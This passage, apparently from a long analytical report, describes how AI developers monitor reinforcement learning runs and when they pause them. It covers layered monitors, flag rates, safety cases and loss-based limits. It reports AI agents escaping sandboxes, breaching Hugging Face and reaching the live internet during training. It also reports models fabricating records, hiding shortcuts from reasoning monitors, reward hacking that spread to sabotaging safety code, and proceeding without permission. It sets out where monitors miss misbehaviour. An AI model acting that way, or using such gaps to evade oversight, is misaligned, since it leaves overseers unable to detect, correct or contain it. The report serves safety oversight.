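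These methods may not have been new to the model. If the original model used a method 5% of the time, a set of 16 answers would not include it 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses its existing methods can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves within a fixed number of attempts. Their proof assumes a fixed set of methods, so it shows that the range can change without a new method, but it doesn't rule out that the model learned one.

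*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), also from October, still describes the question as debated. It notes that the original models already backtrack and check their work, and cites research suggesting that reasoning models mainly learn when to use these habits. That could still matter to a developer, since a habit that is harmless in one setting may be dangerous in another.

The dispute affects when developers should test a model. If training only makes rare strategies common, they could test the original model heavily before the run and learn much of what might appear later. DELTA shows why they should also test checkpoints during the run. The warm-up turned a model that never succeeded into one that further training could improve, and tests of the original model would have missed that change.

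Comparing the methods a model uses could also help detect strategies nobody has named. On one programming question, all 16 of the original model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range it has to examine. A developer could group answers by method at each checkpoint and look for methods absent from a large store of earlier answers. Binary search would be easy to notice once it was common, but catching it when it appeared in one answer in 1,000 would again take thousands of samples.

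## Frontier training runs in 2026: what is watched and what stops a run

Most of the evidence so far comes from games and fairly small language models. Companies training the largest models face the same detection problem with less room for error, because their agents use tools on real computers. OpenAI has described its monitoring in some detail and halted training twice between July and September 2026, so its runs show both what a company watches and what makes it stop.

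### Flags across training steps

In a post on measuring alignment, OpenAI says it tracks misalignment flags across the steps of a reinforcement learning run. A flag is a monitor's report that an agent may have done something unintended, such as misleading a user or exceeding its permissions. Staff use the trend to investigate how training contributes to the behaviour and to decide whether to continue, modify or pause the run.

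The flag rate is a behavioural statistic, but it can change even when the agents behave exactly as before. Suppose monitors flag 1% of coding tasks and 5% of web-browsing tasks. If browsing goes from a tenth of the training tasks to half, the overall rate rises from 1.4% to 3%. OpenAI acknowledges that changing tasks complicate comparisons. To compare finished models, it has each one continue the same stored conversations, while another model simulates their tools' responses. A developer could compare checkpoints in the same way.

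OpenAI gives no flag rate at which a run has to stop. Staff therefore have to decide while looking at a curve, and they may have reasons to want the run to continue. For this reason, guides such as *What Broke & Why* advise setting limits beforehand.

Flags also measure misbehaviour, so they can miss a new ability that involves none. An agent that discovers a much better way of finding software flaws, and uses it only on the programs it was told to examine, has done nothing wrong, so only a test of its ability would reveal the change.

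OpenAI gives "auditor agents" a lot of compute to search for misbehavior that its fixed tests do not cover. The agents change the task, observe the model's response and adapt their next attempt. In one case they found a model fabricating replacement records without telling the user. When an audit exposes a gap, staff confirm the finding and write a fixed test for it. This resembles training a separate attacker against KataGo, and in both cases a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety.

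Test results are harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect them to behave better when they recognise a test. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests seem more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often a model will misbehave.

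### Flags that rise together and flags that disappear

A flag for reward hacking can be a sign of wider misalignment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments where those tricks worked. When the model learned to reward hack, its scores on all their misalignment tests rose together. In one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time, although nobody had trained it to.

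Reward hacking is fairly easy to count when the loopholes are known, but the count would give no early warning of misbehaviour that is harder to test, because scores for that misbehaviour rose at the same time as the hacking. The two also don't always rise together. When the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting, it still hacked but mostly did not become misaligned in other ways. A high hacking rate is therefore a good reason to run the other tests, but it can't adequately replace them.

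A falling flag rate can be more misleading than a rising one. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts discussed in the reasoning would have shown a large improvement.

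Suppose a monitor that reads both reasoning and actions catches 90% of the shortcuts a model discusses and 20% of those it does not. If the model takes 1,000 shortcuts and discusses 900, the monitor flags 830. If it later takes another 1,000 but discusses only 600, the monitor flags 620. Flags fall by a quarter even though the model takes just as many shortcuts.

Developers are reluctant to stop reading a model's reasoning because it is so informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Google cites its accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers who follow that rule still need to count shortcuts without relying on the reasoning, for example by using tasks with planted loopholes, and check that this count keeps rising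 and falling with the count they get from reading the reasoning.

### Four layers of review

The monitoring system that OpenAI described on October 29, 2026 uses little compute on most activity and more on anything suspicious. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news account, lists four layers, which OpenAI numbers from 0 to 3:

- Layer 0 consists of probes that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as many cases as possible, at the price of false alarms.
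- In layer 1, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, its reasoning and its use of tools.
- In layer 2, an investigating agent reads the whole history and can run code in an isolated environment. A security investigator looks for events that need intervention, and an alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying.
- In layer 3, which OpenAI uses for sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

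The probes are the part most likely to miss unanticipated behaviour, because developers train them on known kinds of behaviour. OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag.

That sample is much more likely to reveal a common problem than a rare one. If the probes miss a new kind of misbehaviour completely, each case has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. The chance that at least one case has reached the reviewer is about even after 14 independent cases, and it reaches 95% only after 59. The reviewer also has to recognise the behaviour. The sample is still useful for estimating how much the probes miss. If the reviewer confirms ten cases in the random 5%, the probes have probably missed around 200 in all.

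NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model, as does internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These runs therefore do not depend on this sample. In August, OpenAI had described the probes as the first step for training runs too. Skipping them removes one place where an unfamiliar strategy could go unnoticed, but detection then depends entirely on what the reviewer model flags as suspicious.

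The reviewer checks these runs at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. If an agent works for three hours without a break and misbehaves in the first ten minutes, the check may come almost three hours later. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying recorded behaviour from the company's worst incident. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's misalignment monitors were not running during that evaluation. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after first leaving the sandbox.

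The replay suggests that the older system's worst fault was incomplete coverage, since monitors detect nothing in runs where nobody has switched them on. It is weaker evidence of how the newer system would perform in a new kind of incident, because OpenAI built that system after studying this incident.

Anthropic has published monitoring figures for its internal agents, which do research and engineering work and are not in training. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that the company assesses its monitoring by coverage, latency and escalation rate. Across more than a billion decisions, monitors blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A separate system that examines records afterwards identified one or two cases per thousand. These figures don't measure how many problems the monitors missed. To estimate that,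 a company has to plant known misbehaviour in the traffic or have people review a random sample.

### Why OpenAI paused training in the summer

The July incident did not involve Astra, a model OpenAI was developing at the time. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then decided job by job what could resume.

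Evidence about Astra arrived while this work was under way. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reports that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in programming and cybersecurity. Together with expert assessments, they led the company to conclude that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

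- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

The level determines when a model needs safeguards under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one at the higher level, Critical, needs them during development, even if the company never intends to release it. OpenAI therefore paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

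On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as the two developments that had added urgency to the company's safety work. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It is harder to establish how much each development contributed. A later OpenAI post mentions only the Hugging Face incident as preceding the two-week pause. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes a further reason from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

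OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after new safety and security requirements were in place. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had acted 25 days earlier on the weaker finding that it could not rule this out. If it had waited for confirmation, work on a dangerous model would have continued under the old controls for almost four more weeks.

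Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to develop exploits for known flaws, so the test could not measure any further progress. OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, and built a replacement from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During this test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws, which a score based only on the 20 planned flaws would not have shown.

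OpenAI had anticipated the danger in Astra's progress. It had published its framework in December 2023 and had tested earlier models for this skill. The case is good evidence that a company can act on a named test before the result is certain, but it is no evidence that the same tests would have revealed a strategy outside cybersecurity. OpenAI does not report when in Astra's training the ability appeared.

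### September: an alarm in 15 minutes and a stop after hours

On September 20, a model in training reached the live internet during a search task that was supposed to run entirely offline, and sent an outside chatbot a request for help. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

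Among the measured delays between unwanted behaviour and an alarm, this one is the closest to what a developer would want. It comes from a real training run, and nobody had planted the misbehaviour. The event was also easy to detect, because a model without permission to use the internet should never reach it, and a single occurrence was enough, as with an invariant check.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic shutdown failed and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI's August post had said that on-call teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary is false. If that standard applied to this alert, the run should have been paused two hours earlier.

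In its written safety argument for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and making further attempts to break the system.

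OpenAI paused training of its latest models hours after saying it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

The table sets out what prompted each restriction and what ended it or was supposed to end it.

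| Trigger | What OpenAI stopped | Condition for resuming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face incident, July | Frontier models running code or internet tools in research clusters | Review of each job under new controls |
| Incident and safety concerns, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks; the largest run until August 28 | Stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment requirements |
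| Possible Critical cyber capability, August 7 | Work on Astra below the new security standard | Meeting that standard |
| Breach during training, September 20 | The affected run, then training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Confirmation of the fix and further testing |

An incident, a capability test and an alert about a single event prompted these decisions. OpenAI does not attribute any of them to a trend in a training curve. The misalignment flags may have contributed, since Altman mentioned misalignment, but the company has not published a case in which a rising flag rate alone stopped a run.

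Test results can also block a release after training has finished. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more often went ahead without asking permission. The company hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, and staff can check early checkpoints from those runs for the same two faults.

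### What a run needs before it continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would be modelled on the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this standard an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to be as rigorous about AI, because complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

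The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several requirements:

- Agents and people review the training tasks, and developers adjust the graders to penalise attempts to exploit them.
- Developers track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels that block the run.
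- Automated graders cannot see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so training does not directly reward the model for hiding its intentions.
- Staff use checkpoints from frontier runs to look for weaknesses in the sandbox and the surrounding systems.
- Transcripts go into storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

The rule about graders addresses the problem that Google found by accident. Using checkpoints is also sensible, because a sandbox that contained last month's model may not contain this month's. But such a test needs its own safety analysis, since it asks a possibly dangerous model to find a way out.

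*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 (Bu) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of who decides whether a run goes ahead. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, a prepared plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

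If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within the time allowed, the run pauses automatically. This would help if the person on call were asleep, but it might not have helped on September 20, when someone began reviewing the alert within three minutes. OpenAI's August rule covers that situation better because it sets a deadline for establishing that the alert is false, not just for acknowledging it.

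The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each move from research to internal use and from internal use to release. It also set a simpler rule that bans live internet access during frontier training. This rule does not require anyone to predict a strategy, and it limits the harm an undetected one could do.

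### Test schedules in company policies and the EU code

Most published safety policies are less specific about training runs. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models, finds that the policies share commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before adequate safeguards do. They also set timetables for testing, although the details differ.

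The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The companies revise their policies often, so each row gives a date.

| Document | When to assess a model | What a dangerous result leads to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | Stronger safeguards, or a pause in training if the company cannot provide them |
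| Anthropic, version 3, February 2026 | Risk reports every three to six months | A published account of the risk and the safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | Regular tests, with alert thresholds meant to give warning before the next round | A review of the safety case before release and, for some AI research abilities, before large-scale internal use |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Lighter tests at trigger points that the company defines, and a full assessment before release | Development, release or use may go ahead only if the company judges the risk acceptable |

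Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in method. Scheduling assessments by effective compute suits pretraining, where abilities tend to grow with compute, but it can miss an entire reinforcement learning run. Suppose a developer assesses a model after pretraining and then adds 50% more effective compute through reinforcement learning. The total is 1.5 times what it was at the assessment, well short of the fourfold increase that would trigger another one. Only the calendar limit then applies, and it could come too late, since DELTA's model went from failing its puzzles to mastering them within days.

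Google DeepMind's alert thresholds address the gap between tests more directly. If a score has never risen by more than five points between tests and the dangerous level is 60, an alert at 55 should leave time to act. But this only works if progress is steady. A capability jump could take the score from 20 to 80 between two tests, and the alert would then come after the score had passed the dangerous level.

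Anthropic's policy change also shows that a company can withdraw a stopping rule. Axios reports that Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities got too far ahead of the company. In version 3 of the policy, Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what competitors do.

The EU code's condition for going ahead covers development as well as release, but companies choose their own trigger points. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets EU and Californian requirements, applies its risk assessment to models deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. A model that is still in training may therefore not be covered yet. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that OpenAI must consider updating its reports on its most capable models at least every six months,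 and must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities. Six months is reasonable for keeping a regulator informed but far too long for detecting a change during a run.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes a limit that does not require anyone to list dangerous skills. He argues that AI companies should compare their models by pretraining loss, measured on text the models have not seen. They would agree not to go below a set loss until methods for understanding and monitoring AI reach a stated milestone, such as a successor to monitoring written reasoning.

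The case is based on what has happened as OpenAI's loss fell. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Loss | What appeared at about that level | Typical probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) | 37% |
| 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) | 40% |
| Below 0.80 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics | over 45% |
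| 0.76 | Solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further major capabilities | 50% to 51% |

A falling loss gives developers a reason for caution before anyone has identified a new ability. But Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and does not know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. Developers could therefore use loss to decide when to test more widely, but not what to test for.

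Setting a limit on loss has some practical difficulties. OpenAI measured these losses on its own internal code, and another company's data would give different figures. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss can't reach zero, and no one knows how low it can go. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, the same step removes only 13%. A limit of 0.70 could therefore represent a large advance or a modest one.

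A more serious problem is that the measure covers only pretraining. Pachocki lists this among its weaknesses, noting that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, including what reinforcement learning adds. He also thinks that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

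OpenAI's graph supports Kaplan. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. A loss limit set just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

The objection is close to decisive for capability jumps during reinforcement learning. Developers measure the base model's loss before such a run begins, so the figure stays the same whatever the agent learns later. It would not have registered the jump in DELTA. If a limit based on loss also led companies to do more reinforcement learning, it would increase the kind of training that it cannot measure. Pachocki proposes combining loss with other measurements, and at least one of these would need to track the agent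 throughout the run.

Any threshold also has to allow for the time it takes to stop. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares waiting for a dangerous model with driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes are weaker than expected. Westover is criticising plans that halt a company when auditors reject its safety case for deploying a model, but the argument also applies to limits on loss or test scores.

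Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that commercial pressure will lead reviewers to accept weak ones. As a stopgap, Westover would restrict AI research directly, for example by barring companies from using models made in the past six months to develop new ones. Westover concedes that a safety-case system could also hold up progress for too long.

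OpenAI's guidelines partly address the first objection because they require a safety case before training continues, rather than waiting until deployment. The second is harder to address because the safety case for the September run contained a false assumption about internet access. The brakes in that run also worked less well than expected.

Developers can allow for a slow response by setting a limit well short of the danger. For a named skill such as hacking, they can at least use test results to estimate how far away the danger is. They cannot do this with loss, because nobody knows which abilities will appear next or how much further loss must fall before they do.
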